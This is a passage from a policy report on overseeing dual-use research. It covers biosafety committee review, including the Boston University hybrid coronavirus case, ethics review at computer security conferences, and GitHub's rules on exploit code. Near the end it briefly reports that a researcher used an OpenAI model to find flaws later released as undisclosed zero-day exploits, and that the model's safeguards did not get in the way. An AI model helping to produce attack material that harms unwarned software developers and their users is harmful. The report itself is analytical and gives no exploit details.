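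If the researcher expects the altered strain to be weak enough for biosafety level 2, the committee cannot approve that level on its own. Under current rules, committees must obtain NIH's approval before lowering containment for any project, according to the agency's comparison of those rules with proposed new ones (NIH, 2026). The proposal would limit this requirement mostly to first requests involving organisms in risk groups 3 and 4. NIH would also have to approve work with new or emerging organisms that have no recommended containment level. Even then, it would be deciding how securely to do the experiment, the same question the committee has already considered.

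A committee has at least five members. At least two must have no other connection with the institution, and they represent the surrounding community. Most of the others are the institution's scientists and safety staff, so the institution employs most of the people who judge its research.

### Accidents and misuse

Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to dangerous organisms and toxins, or their accidental release, while biosecurity means preventing their theft or deliberate misuse. An experiment can raise few biosafety concerns but serious biosecurity ones. Horsepox is not known to cause serious disease in people, so an escape would probably not have endangered the laboratory's neighbours, but the method for making it could also help someone make smallpox.

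The NIH Guidelines came from a fear of accidents, and the review they require is still mostly about containment. A committee has good grounds to approve a project if the laboratory has the right air flow, competent staff and a sound plan for spills. The Guidelines do not require it to consider whether the published result would help an attacker, or whether the knowledge is worth the risk of creating the organism. Members can check a laboratory against a published standard for biosafety level 3, but they have no comparable standard for deciding what people ought to know.

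Some universities assess the risk of misuse separately, as federal policy has required for certain work since 2014. NIH's 2026 draft would also have committees set biosecurity measures "when appropriate". But a university can take biosecurity measures, such as locking its freezers and vetting its staff, without considering whether it should make a particular virus.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

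In 2022 Mohsan Saeed and his colleagues at Boston University wanted to know why the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus caused milder disease than the original strain. They made a chimeric, or hybrid, virus by giving the original strain Omicron's spike protein, and tested it in a type of mouse that is highly susceptible to the virus. Gillum and Vogel (2022) report that the hybrid killed 80 per cent of the mice, whereas the original strain killed all of them and Omicron killed none. The team concluded that Omicron's mildness came mostly from parts of the virus other than the spike protein.

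The university's biosafety committee had approved the research, which took place in a level 3 laboratory. The Boston Public Health Commission, a city body, had also approved it, according to *NEIDL Researchers Refute UK Article about COVID Strain* (2022) in The Brink, the university's own research magazine. A spokesperson told CBS News that the commission had approved a protocol the scientists submitted in March 2020. Omicron did not appear until late 2021, so that protocol cannot have described this experiment. Either the approval was broad enough to cover later variants, or the researchers amended the protocol.

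The team posted a preprint on 14 October 2022, and within days the *Daily Mail* reported that scientists had created a deadly new COVID strain. Emily Erbelding, an official at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, the NIH institute that funds most of this work, said the university should have discussed the experiment with the agency beforehand. CIDRAP's *Lab-made SARS-CoV-2 study prompts gain-of-function questions* cites an official's complaint that the team's original grant application had not specified the work precisely.

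Boston University replied that it had no duty to tell NIAID, because the university had paid for the experiment and NIH grants had only helped to develop the tools and buy equipment. It also denied that this was gain-of-function research, saying the hybrid was less dangerous than the original strain. The team's director was less definite about the reporting rules and called them "a murky world" (Offord, *US Agency to Look into Project on Modified Coronavirus*).

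The argument about funding was stronger than the denial that the work was gain of function. Federal review of potential pandemic pathogens depended on who funded the project, but the biosafety committee had to approve it whoever paid. Whether the work was gain of function depends on which virus the hybrid is compared with. The hybrid was less deadly to mice than the original strain but far deadlier than Omicron, and The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research* reports that it evaded immunity from vaccines. A virus with most of the original strain's virulence and Omicron's ability to evade vaccines might have been worse for a vaccinated population than either parent. The federal policy also depended on what researchers could reasonably anticipate, and the Boston University researchers did the experiment because they did not know how the hybrid would behave.

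Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) quote Syra Madad, an NSABB member who thought the proposal met the criteria for federal review. Jesse Bloom, a virologist at the Fred Hutchinson Cancer Research Center, did not consider the risk particularly high, because the virus circulating among people had already evolved far beyond both parent strains. Some scientists thought a federal panel would have approved the study anyway.

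NIH had also treated similar work differently. Scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had infected mice with coronaviruses carrying an Omicron spike, and the agency said the special review did not apply because they aimed to understand the virus, not to make it more potent. Inglesby objected that review should depend on what an experiment might produce, whatever its purpose. A team in Texas had used partly federal money for related experiments, mostly in cells, and NIH had not sent its proposals to the federal panel either. Boston University could fairly say that these cases gave it no reason to think it should call NIAID.

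The dispute ended with a correction to the paper's acknowledgements. On 20 October Lauer (2022), NIH's deputy director for extramural research, asked the university why the preprint cited five NIH grants, but not whether the experiment should have had federal review. Waters (2022), the university's associate provost for research, replied five days later that the authors should not have cited three of the grants. One of the three had helped pay for the system used to build the hybrid, but she argued that the experiment was outside the grant's scope. The other two had paid for laboratory instruments, and she promised clearer wording about them.

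*Nature* published the study in January 2023. Boston University's *February 2023 IBC Meeting Minutes* (2023) record that the committee's chair, its staff and some members of a subcommittee on dual-use research had met to discuss how to include pending federal recommendations on pandemic pathogens in the university's own reviews. The university was therefore preparing to look beyond containment. However, the letters had not settled whether a university that pays for such an experiment itself must notify anyone in the government.

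### How well do committees work?

There seem to be no national figures on how often biosafety committees refuse projects or require changes. Gillum and Vogel complained in 2022 that there was little evidence about how institutions apply the federal rules, and urged funders to pay for studies. They write that each institution interprets the policies for itself, and that there is no standard procedure for internal review or standard definition of a biosafety officer.

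They also describe a shortage of biosafety staff. These jobs often pay poorly and have high turnover, and many of the people who know the rules best are close to retirement. Researchers cannot use federal grants to pay biosafety staff, so the university has to find the money elsewhere. An understaffed office may give the committee incomplete or incorrect information, and members can then approve a dangerous plan in good faith.

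A committee can be strict and still refuse few projects, since safety staff may persuade researchers to change their plans before anyone votes. More useful measures would be how many projects changed between registration and approval, and how many later had accidents. Even a good plan can fail in the laboratory. In the CDC's 2014 anthrax incident, according to *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, a high-containment laboratory used an unvalidated method to kill the bacteria, then sent them to a less secure laboratory while some were still alive.

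### Published minutes and the draft policy of 2026

NIH has begun to make the committees' work easier to examine. A March 2025 notice requires institutions to post the approved minutes of every committee meeting held since 1 June 2025 (University of Maine, *Biosafety*, 2025). NIH also publishes the names of all members. Institutions can redact private or proprietary information before posting the minutes, so outsiders may not always learn why a committee worried about a project. But they can now start to count how often committees refuse, delay or alter projects.

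In August 2026 NIH proposed to replace the Guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) invited comments until 19 October, and NIH planned to issue a final policy in the autumn, according to its *Biosafety Modernization Initiative Listening Session 6* (2026). The new rules would take effect six months after publication. The main change is in what committees must review. The current Guidelines cover recombinant and synthetic DNA and RNA, so they do not require review of a laboratory that studies a natural pathogen without altering it, although most committees oversee such work anyway. The draft would also cover natural pathogens and toxins that harm people.

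The draft would also exclude genetically modified plants and any research without a known or potential risk to human health. Under the current Guidelines, the virologist with the livestock virus would need her committee's approval to engineer its genes. Under the draft, she might not need it if the virus could not harm people, even though the separate federal policy of July 2026 might prohibit her project.

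A single member or a small group could approve lower-risk projects, which the current Guidelines do not allow. This would give the full committee more time to review dangerous projects, provided that whoever sorts the projects recognises which ones are dangerous. All committees would have to use the same template for minutes, which would make it much easier to compare universities.

Institutions would also have to post their incident reports online, which outsiders must now request under the Freedom of Information Act. Publicity could make laboratories reluctant to admit mistakes. To limit this, the draft would set up a national centre to accept confidential reports of near misses. NIH promises not to use those reports against an institution unless someone caught an infection or an organism escaped into the environment.

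### Should institutions judge their own research?

The case for local review is that a committee knows things no official in Washington can learn from a form. Its members can visit the laboratory, and they may know that its ventilation keeps failing or that the only technician trained for biosafety level 3 is about to leave. Kenneth Berns, writing in *Grand Challenges for Biosafety and Biosecurity*, wanted the investigator and the institution to judge first whether a project raises dual-use concerns, with the funder sharing the responsibility equally.

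A university wants grants, publications and contented scientists, and it loses all three when its committee stops a project. Epstein explains that the health department reviewed dangerous proposals at a level above the funding agency partly to reduce conflicts of interest. Universities have at least as strong a conflict, because they employ both the researchers and most of the people judging them.

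Rules against voting on one's own project help only a little, because the people best able to judge a colleague's experiment often work nearby. During the dispute in 2022, Robert Davey, a microbiologist at the Boston laboratory, publicly defended its safety reviews. Boston University's *Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) October 17, 2023 Meeting Minutes* (2023) lists an R. Davey, apparently the same person, among the thirteen members present. This is not improper, since a committee without such people could not understand the work. The two outside members are independent, but they are easily outvoted and may have to rely on the scientists to explain the risks.

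It would make sense to let the local committee decide how to contain an experiment and have people outside the university decide whether a particularly dangerous one should go ahead. The outsiders would have little need to know the building, because their decision would depend on what the experiment might create and who could misuse it. Boston already had a partial version of this in its public health commission, which could refuse a project without losing a grant. Richard Ebright, the Rutgers biologist, wanted to go further and give the federal rules the force of law.

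But an outside body can judge only the projects that reach it. Boston University decided for itself that its hybrid virus did not need federal review, and NIAID learned of the experiment only after it was finished. However the work is divided, someone needs to check the projects that universities declare exempt, as the audits in the federal policy of July 2026 are meant to do.

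## What do computer security conferences require, and what becomes of papers that fail?

The leading computer security conferences expect authors to consider whom their research could harm and to report any flaw they find to someone who can fix it, normally before submitting the paper. Conference chairs can reject a paper on ethical grounds, but there seem to be no published figures on how often they do. Many more papers have probably failed because they lacked a required section. Rejected authors can try another conference of equal standing.

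### Harm to people outside the study

The hybrid coronavirus needed approval from Boston University's biosafety committee, but a dangerous project in computer security often needs no approval from any university committee. University ethics boards review only research on human subjects, which includes research that collects people's private data. Suppose a doctoral student discovers how to open a popular electronic door lock from the street. If she experiments only on locks she has bought herself, the board has nothing to review, even though her paper could help burglars enter any home with that lock.

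*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) also reports that researchers outside the United States may have no ethics board, and that a board may decline to consider how a researcher should disclose a security flaw. USENIX, which runs the USENIX Security conference, therefore warns authors that its reviewers may still have concerns about a study that a university board has approved.

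### Encore and "Hypocrite Commits"

Two studies did much to convince the field that it needed its own review. In 2015 Sam Burnett and Nick Feamster published Encore, a method of measuring internet censorship. Participating websites added code to their pages that made visitors' browsers try to load material a government might be blocking. Visitors generally did not know this was happening, and in a repressive country, requesting a banned page could get them into trouble.

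The networking conference that accepted Encore printed a statement of ethical concerns on the paper's first page. For *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) asked security researchers what they thought of such statements. One former chair saw them as a warning to others, while another interviewee thought they set a bad precedent. A third pointed out that authors often share a preprint without the statement, so many readers never see it. Publishing with a statement is also a weak form of restraint, since readers still get the whole method.

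For "Hypocrite Commits", researchers at the University of Minnesota tested whether someone could slip security flaws into open-source software, which anyone may inspect and propose changes to. Without asking for consent, they sent deliberately flawed changes to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. According to Sri Ramulu and colleagues, the researchers did not realise that this made the developers participants in an experiment, and they had not obtained approval from their ethics board. During peer review they were told to consult the board, which decided that the project was not human-subjects research.

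The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), another leading conference, accepted the paper for 2021, but the authors withdrew it after the Linux developers objected. The conference's reviewers had noticed a problem but left it to a board whose definition of human subjects did not cover the case. Neither the reviewers nor the board seems to have judged whether the researchers had treated the developers fairly, much as the virologist's funder, her biosafety committee and her editor could each leave the question of misuse to the others.

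### From the Menlo Report to ethics committees

Security researchers had been discussing such problems for years. In 2009 some of them were arguing over botnets, networks of hijacked computers that criminals control remotely. A researcher who infiltrates one can learn how it works, but may also interfere with the computers of people who do not know they are part of it. These debates led to the Menlo Report of 2012, which adapted the ethical principles of medical research to computing. It has four principles:

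- Beneficence, which includes weighing the likely harms against the benefits.
- Respect for persons, which includes informed consent and protection for vulnerable people.
- Justice, meaning fairness in how researchers treat people.
- Respect for law and the public interest.

The Menlo Report had little visible effect on the conferences at first. Hantke and colleagues read 99 calls for papers, which set out the rules for authors, from the four leading security conferences. USENIX Security added one sentence on research ethics in 2013, but none of the four mentioned the report until IEEE S&P did in 2022. The people Hantke and colleagues interviewed found it hard to apply and too focused on the problems of its time. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it, according to Sri Ramulu and colleagues.

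IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up the first research ethics committees in 2022. Nine of the 20 people whom Hantke and colleagues interviewed named "Hypocrite Commits" as a reason ethics review had become more formal, though one thought the case had only sped up a change already under way. Five mentioned the growth of the conferences. In the 2000s a programme committee could meet in one room and discuss every submission, and the chairs could watch for ethical problems informally. The field outgrew that arrangement, so the conferences gave the job to a few people. Submissions have more than doubled since 2020 alone.

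The table shows how the four conferences now differ. The other two are the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS) and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS).

| Conference | First mention of ethics in its call | Who examines flagged papers | Ethics section in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | 2013 | Ethics committee since 2022 | Mandatory in 2025 and 2026, recommended for 2027 |
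| NDSS | 2015 | Ethical Review Board | Not mandatory for all papers as of early 2026 |
| IEEE S&P | 2017 | Ethics committee since 2022 | Not mandatory for all papers as of early 2026 |
| CCS | 2017 | Chairs of each subject track | The 2026 template has one, outside the page limit |

The Internet Society's *Proceedings of the 2026 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium* (2026) lists the members of the NDSS board. At CCS, the chairs who judge a paper's ethics also judge its science. They know the subject well, but nobody outside the ordinary review looks at the paper.

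### What USENIX Security asks of authors

In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. It allowed an extra page for the section so that authors would not have to cut their results. For 2026, it also required authors to include a stakeholder analysis in that section or justify another approach. A stakeholder is anyone the research could affect, including companies, society at large and the researchers themselves.

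The student with the door lock would start by listing the owners of the lock, its manufacturer, and her own research team. She would describe how the experiments might have affected each of them and how publication might affect them, now and in future. She would have to consider violations of people's rights as well as tangible harm such as burglary. Then she would explain what she had done to reduce each harm and which harms remained. Finally, she would justify separately her decision to do the research and her decision to publish it. USENIX told authors that the right choice is sometimes not to do the work, or not to publish it once it is finished.

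The conference also expects researchers to tell the responsible company about a flaw as soon as they discover it. The chairs may reject a paper if its authors have not done so before submission and do not give a convincing reason for waiting. This rule probably protects the public more directly than the written analysis, because it gives the company time to fix the flaw before attackers can read the paper. Researchers may have good reasons for an exception. Some of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees mentioned companies that had broken agreements about when to publish, and hardware makers that need a long time to change a product.

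USENIX also presses authors to release their code and data so that others can check the results. If a paper describes an attack, that could mean releasing a working tool. The 2026 rules let authors withhold such material until a defence was in place if they explained why.

When they registered a paper, authors had to confirm that the team had considered the ethics of the work and believed it had acted ethically. The chairs could reject a paper without review if the ethics appendix was missing, inadequate or wrongly named. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025), which cites the new requirement, suggests that security papers often deal poorly with ethics because their authors are unaware of the implications of their work.

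The conference then relaxed the rule. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), for the 2027 conference, makes the ethics appendix optional but strongly encouraged. Reviewers will still consider the ethics of every submission, and the chairs can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX gives no explicit reason for the change, but it expects familiar kinds of research to need little analysis and wants authors and reviewers to concentrate on work with new or substantial risks. The ACM CCS template for 2026 refers authors to the 2026 USENIX policy for guidance, which USENIX has since loosened.

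### How the chairs decide on a flagged paper

A paper reaches the ethics committee only if a reviewer flags it on the review form. One or two committee members then read it, assess how the authors dealt with the problem, and send them questions through the submission system. After the authors reply, the committee makes a recommendation to the programme chairs, who decide what happens to the paper. The committee has no formal power to reject it. The chairs can also accept a paper with a published statement, as happened with Encore.

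The student would probably face questions about the manufacturer. If she had forgotten to warn it, she could do so while the paper was under review, and the chairs could still accept the paper. The "Hypocrite Commits" team could not have repaired its mistake, because the developers had already spent time on the flawed changes. Hantke and colleagues' interviewees likewise regarded rejection as a last resort after discussion with the authors, most appropriate when the harm is serious and irreversible.

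Most of them thought the chairs should reject unethical research even if the results were important. One junior researcher disagreed, arguing that more people can work on a defence once a problem is public. That argument has some force when attackers could easily find the same flaw, but much less when the objection is to how the researchers treated people. Accepting the paper would then reward the researchers and encourage others to treat people the same way.

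The process depends heavily on the reviewers, who are technical specialists and may not notice an ethical problem. One interviewee suggested that the committee also check a random sample of papers that nobody has flagged. A small sample would catch few bad papers, but it would show how many the reviewers were missing.

The committees also have limited expertise. For the first one at USENIX Security, the chairs asked 15 experienced members of the programme committee to handle flagged papers. In 2025 the conference added philosophers and paired each with a technical reviewer. Two interviewees said this had worked well. The PLOS committee on horsepox had sought no such outside help.

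### Rejections for form and rejections for ethics

Hantke and colleagues write that the mandatory ethics section surprised many authors in 2025. They report that USENIX Security, which accepts submissions in two cycles a year, rejected over 20 per cent in the first cycle, mainly because ethics sections were missing. Their source is a message from that year's chairs, which *An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes in part. The chairs wrote that they had administratively rejected 350 of 2,385 submissions (14.7 per cent) for breaking the submission policies, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second.

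The two accounts are compatible. The 245 rejections would exceed 20 per cent of first-cycle submissions if there were fewer than 1,225 of them, about half the year's total. The rate in the second cycle would then have been at most about 9 per cent. But the passage Doupé quotes does not mention ethics. The submission policies covered several other things, and USENIX also required a section on sharing data and code that year. The number of papers rejected for lacking an ethics section is therefore less certain than the total of 245.

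Unclear wording may have caused some of the failures. In August 2024, shortly before the first deadline, USENIX told authors they "must consider" the ethics of their work. A later version of the call said "must consider and discuss", and its submission instructions listed the separate ethics section among the changes since the first cycle. Someone who had thought carefully about ethics but written nothing down could have misread the earlier version as not requiring a written discussion.

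A missing section is also weak evidence that the research was unethical. Under a strict rule, the chairs would reject a harmless paper on encryption if it lacked the section, but would send a reckless experiment with a well-written section on to full review. The figure of 20 per cent therefore reflects how strictly the conference enforced a formal rule. It is not comparable with the *Nature* journals' count of worrying papers, because those editors were looking for papers that might be dangerous.

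Hantke and colleagues do not say how many papers chairs rejected for unethical research. Two of their interviewees said that few submissions had ever raised serious ethical concerns. The conferences could show how many they reject on these grounds by publishing anonymised summaries of their decisions. The study recommends such summaries so that researchers can learn where the limits are.

### Do the written sections change anything?

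Authors write about ethics more than they used to. Hantke and colleagues searched the four conferences' papers from 2000 to 2024 for typical ethics vocabulary. It was largely absent until the late 2000s, but in 2024 it appeared in 22.3 per cent of papers, ranging from 16.5 per cent at CCS to 28.3 per cent at USENIX Security. None of the four had yet made an ethics section mandatory. Some of the increase may reflect more research on human behaviour, where authors have long discussed ethics.

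A word search cannot measure how well a paper discusses ethics. Sri Ramulu and colleagues manually examined all 1,154 papers that the four conferences published in 2024. Authors mostly reported that an ethics board had approved the study, that they had protected participants, or that they had disclosed a flaw responsibly. They seldom weighed harms against benefits, even though Encore was controversial because people disagreed about whether knowledge of censorship justified the risk to users. Sri Ramulu and colleagues also interviewed 24 people in the field, who wanted research to be ethical but differed in the values they applied and the decisions they reached.

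Making the section compulsory produced some empty text. Two junior researchers told Hantke and colleagues that they had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. A senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which made passwords less secure because they led people to reuse them. A former chair said "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the new rule. Six interviewees thought some kinds of work, such as cryptography studies, did not need a long discussion.

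But more than half of the 20 interviewees said that writing an ethics section helped them reflect on their research. One had thought about ethics more for USENIX Security 2025 than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for new papers. The interviewees may have been more interested in ethics than their colleagues, since they agreed to be interviewed about it. Still, even an author who copies an ethics section learns that someone may ask about it, which could influence the next project.

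The best argument for making the ethics section mandatory came from an interviewee, who said that the worst problems arise in papers whose authors do not realise that ethics applies to them. The Minnesota team had made this mistake. Most authors who write an optional section will already have thought about ethics, so USENIX's rule for 2027 relies more on reviewers to identify papers whose authors have not. Hantke and colleagues still recommend a section in every paper, with a short checklist for authors whose work poses no risk. One of them, Ben Stock, co-chaired the 2026 conference, according to USENIX, so they are not entirely neutral. But the checklist is a sensible compromise, because it would make everybody consider ethics without requiring a page of text from those with nothing to report.

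None of this helps people the research has already harmed. By the time reviewers saw "Hypocrite Commits", the developers had received the flawed changes. Rejection can still prevent harm that comes from publication, such as burglars learning how to open the lock, and it may deter other researchers from similar experiments. However, Hantke and colleagues point out that a team that never hears of an unpublished study may repeat it and harm more people.

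Earlier advice would be better, but it has been hard to provide. Researchers have proposed registering studies in advance, as medical researchers do, and setting up boards shared between institutions to review projects before they start. Three junior interviewees wanted to consult an ethics committee while planning their work, but at least four senior ones thought the committees did not have the time. Two senior interviewees recalled an advice service that closed because few people used it. One reason was that the authors who most needed advice had often not noticed that their work raised an ethical question.

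### Where a refused paper can go

One of Hantke and colleagues' interviewees recalled a paper that one of the four leading conferences rejected on ethical grounds and another accepted. This is one person's recollection, without details about the paper. Its authors may have addressed the objection before resubmitting it, or the second conference's reviewers may have missed the problem. But such outcomes are likely, since each conference sets its own rules and chooses its own reviewers, and half of the interviewees complained that a conference's rules also changed from year to year.

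A paper refused by all four conferences could still appear at a less prestigious one. Two interviewees were not worried by this. They said such publications have "basically no impact" and count for little when universities assess researchers. They have a point about academics, because a doctoral student who wants a university job needs papers at the leading conferences and so has a strong reason to follow those conferences' rules from the start. Rejection by any one journal matters less to biologists, who have more good journals to choose from.

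A conference can threaten an author's career only if the other leading conferences refuse the paper too. If one of them accepts it, the author loses a few months but no prestige. A shared ethics committee would prevent this, and the interviewees rated the idea 4 out of 5 on average. They doubted it was practical, because the conferences have tight timetables and belong to different organisations. Many preferred a joint body that would set common principles and leave decisions on individual papers to each conference. Common principles would reduce disagreement between conferences, but a refusal at one would still not bind the others.

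Conferences could warn one another about papers they refuse for ethical reasons. The calls for USENIX Security 2026 and 2027 already allow the chairs to show a confidential submission to the chairs of other conferences, to find authors who have submitted the same paper twice. Sharing papers refused on ethical grounds would require a change to the rules, and authors should have a chance to show that they have dealt with the objection. Journal editors would need a similar way to share manuscripts if they wanted to pass on security refusals.

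The career argument also does not apply to company researchers who do not need academic publications, or to people who want to misuse the results. USENIX lets authors post preprints and give talks while their papers are under review, so the student's method may already be public when the chairs decide. If she has also put working code online, only the site that hosts it can take it down.

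## Can GitHub act as a gatekeeper for exploit code?

GitHub can remove exploit code from its site within hours, but by then other people may have copied it, and the author can post it elsewhere. Since 2021, its policy has also been to leave up most exploits that serve research.

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code, and Microsoft has owned it since 2018. Security researchers use it to publish proof-of-concept exploits, which show that an attacker could use a software flaw. No editor or committee approves the code first. If a student posted code that opens a popular door lock, GitHub would probably hear of it only when someone complained. In its 2021 community guidelines, GitHub said it relied on users to report problems.

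### The ProxyLogon removal of March 2021

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft announced that a Chinese hacking group was exploiting four flaws in Exchange Server, its email software for organisations. The flaws were zero-days, meaning attackers had used them before a fix existed. Microsoft released fixes that week, but each organisation had to install them on its own servers. Vice's *Researcher Publishes Code to Exploit Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities on GitHub* cites estimates that hackers broke into at least 30,000 servers in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide.

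On 10 March Nguyen Jang, an independent researcher, posted on GitHub a proof-of-concept exploit that combined two of the flaws, known as ProxyLogon. He had worked it out from Microsoft's fixes. The code did not run as posted, but three other researchers got it to work with some changes. GitHub took it down within hours. Jang told Vice that he accepted the removal. He had wanted to warn people to update their servers while they still could, and he thought the code would help researchers studying the flaws.

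Others in the field were angrier than Jang. Dave Kennedy, who founded the security company TrustedSec, objected that GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had removed a researcher's exploit code for a Microsoft product that the company had already fixed. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Yanks Exchange Server Exploit Proof Of Concept Code From GitHub*, he began to consider leaving GitHub.

### Did Microsoft order the removal?

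The Record's *GitHub to review its exploit-hosting policy in light of recent scandal* (2021) states, without giving a source, that Microsoft's security team removed the code six hours after Jang uploaded it.

GitHub, however, told CyberScoop that it had disabled the code under its own rules, after reports that it exploited a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were using (*GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*). Its email to Jang also cited those rules, according to Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021). The security researcher Marcus Hutchins highly doubted that Microsoft had played any part and thought the code had simply broken GitHub's rule on active exploits, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity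 Community Unhappy With GitHub's Proposed Policy Updates* reports that GitHub had also removed some similar exploits for other companies' software, although some critics alleged that it had left them up.

More evidence supports GitHub's account, though much of it comes from GitHub. The company did not say who had sent the reports. If Microsoft's security team sent them and GitHub's staff then applied the usual rule, both accounts would be partly right. Even without pressure from Microsoft, GitHub had a conflict of interest, because the exploit embarrassed its parent company.

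### Should GitHub have removed the code?

Hutchins defended the removal, saying that more than 50,000 Exchange servers still lacked the fix. At least ten hacking groups were already exploiting the flaws, but Dark Reading described Jang's code as the first fully functional public exploit. It could therefore have helped criminals who could not write their own. Some analysts told CyberScoop that small organisations could not always install fixes quickly. Matt Graeber, of the security firm Red Canary, wanted researchers to keep exploits private and publish advice on defence based on what they had learned.

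On the other side, Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, argued that a public exploit can give an organisation the incentive it needs to install a fix. Tenable's *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* argues that the removal stopped defenders from analysing the exploit while attacks continued. Skilled attackers could also build their own exploit, since Jang had needed only the published fixes and about a week.

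A short removal seems easier to justify the more it kept the code from unskilled attackers, who had no exploit of their own. Tenable's objection is fair, but other researchers could have given defenders the code privately. A permanent removal is much harder to justify, because the number of unprotected servers falls over time and the code stays useful for teaching and testing. GitHub seems to have reached a similar view, since it later let Jang and others upload the code again, according to The Record.

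### From the April draft to the June policy

On 29 April GitHub's chief security officer, Mike Hanley, proposed new rules and invited public comments until 1 June. *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (Hanley, 2021) distinguished actively harmful content, which GitHub would ban, from code "at rest" for research, which it welcomed.

The draft banned exploits "in support of ongoing and active attacks that are causing harm". It also allowed GitHub to restrict a research exploit that still posed a risk if people were reporting abuse. Most commenters were unhappy, according to SecurityWeek. Jason Lang, of TrustedSec, said the wording put GitHub in charge of deciding what counted as harm, and that one person might apply it to a single exploit and another to all of Metasploit, a large collection of exploits. Robert Graham, of Errata Security, pointed out that hackers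 had already automated the download of his code for their attacks, so under the draft he would technically have broken the rules.

GitHub published the final version of its updated policies on 4 June. Hanley wrote in GitHub's *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) that the company now explicitly permitted dual-use security research and would assume that its authors meant well. He also defined the harm GitHub wanted to prevent and promised owners could appeal.

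The rules that GitHub had in force in July 2026 keep all of this, including the same definition of harm. They treat exploit code in three ways:

- Exploits, malware and descriptions of flaws are welcome if people can use them for research, even if criminals could use them too.
- Using GitHub in direct support of an unlawful attack is banned if it causes "technical harms", meaning overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss. The ban covers delivering malware to victims and running the servers that control an attack. It applies only to material that had no dual-use purpose before the abuse began, which answers Graham's objection.
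- GitHub may restrict an otherwise permitted exploit in rare cases of very widespread abuse, when an attack campaign is using GitHub to distribute it.

In the third case, GitHub usually puts the code behind a login and removes it only as a last resort. It tries to contact the owner and later lifts the restriction where feasible. It does not aim to purge every copy from the site. An owner who disagrees can use a form to ask GitHub to restore the code or the account. GitHub also recommends, but does not require, that owners label harmful material and give a contact address for complaints. GitHub is stricter about npm, its service from which programmers install ready-made software, because it does not regard npm as a place for research.

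These rules would probably not have justified removing Jang's code. GitHub removed it in March 2021 because attackers were exploiting the flaws. The Hacker News' *GitHub Updates Policy to Remove Exploit* (2021) also describes the new policy as one under which GitHub steps in when attackers are using its site to deliver the exploit. GitHub would have needed evidence that attackers were fetching Jang's copy, and it is hard to see how it could have had much after six hours.

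However, GitHub still has a lot of freedom. Its general rules reserve "full discretion" over how to punish a violation, up to closing the account, and it promises to interpret them in favour of protecting users as a whole. The definition of harm is also unclear about data theft, the main purpose of many of the Exchange attacks, because "data loss" could include theft or mean only destruction.

### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

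GitHub has had little difficulty deciding what to do about plain malware. In December 2025 it removed repositories (project folders) that were advertised as containing exploits but infected anyone who downloaded them, according to ThaiCERT's *New WebRAT Malware Campaign Disguises Itself as Fake Vulnerability Exploit Code* (2025). Attackers have also used the site itself to carry out attacks, which the policy clearly forbids. *React2STEAL Exploits React2Shell via GitHub Actions* (McDaniel, 2026) describes how attackers used hijacked GitHub accounts to break into web servers and publish the stolen passwords and keys in public repositories.

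The problem with malware is finding it all. A blogger used a simple script to find 10,000 malicious repositories and published the list, and GitHub deleted every one. But Orchid Files' *What does GitHub's security team even do?* complains that thousands of similar repositories remained, and that anyone could find them with GitHub's search box. In December 2026 The Hacker News reported that the security company JFrog had linked another 1,559 GitHub repositories to a malware campaign. GitHub evidently removes malicious repositories when it is given a list, but it has not stopped similar ones from appearing.

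Two researchers who published real exploits in 2026 gave GitHub much harder decisions. Between early April and late May, someone using the name Nightmare-Eclipse released attack tools for six Windows flaws without waiting for Microsoft to fix them. The researcher claimed to have reported bugs and received insults and silence in response. GitHub closed the account around 23 May without giving a public reason, according to Windows Central's *I have proof for every single word*. Under its policy, GitHub prefers to temporarily restrict a particular piece of code, so closing the whole account was unusually severe, and outsiders cannot tell which rule it applied.

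The second researcher, known as bikini, published a collection called Exploitarium in June. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researcher Behind 'Exploitarium' Explains Release of Undisclosed Zero-Day Exploits* counts more than 30 exploits, mostly for open-source software, whose developers had received no warning. Bikini had used an OpenAI model to search for flaws, but claimed to have checked the results and typed the exploits by hand. If so, AI found the flaws but did not write the attack code. Bikini also said the model's safeguards had caused no trouble.

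Accounts differ on whether GitHub removed Exploitarium. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026), dated 30 June, calls the repository "now-removed". But LevelBlue's *Exploitarium* (2026) describes it as still growing and lists its contents folder by folder, with additions up to 4 July. LevelBlue's inventory is the better evidence. LevelBlue also reports that bikini had moved twelve older repositories into the collection and deleted the originals, which might explain SC Media's description. GitHub could also have removed Exploitarium briefly and then restored it.

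If GitHub left Exploitarium up, it treated two similar releases very differently, and the one it acted against targeted Microsoft's products. This revives the suspicion of 2021. But GitLab, a competitor, also suspended Nightmare-Eclipse a few days later. Notebookcheck (2026) gives GitLab's reason as hosting weaponised zero-day exploits. GitLab has no stake in Windows, so GitHub may have had a good reason too. It could have dispelled much of the suspicion by stating one.

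### What does removal achieve?

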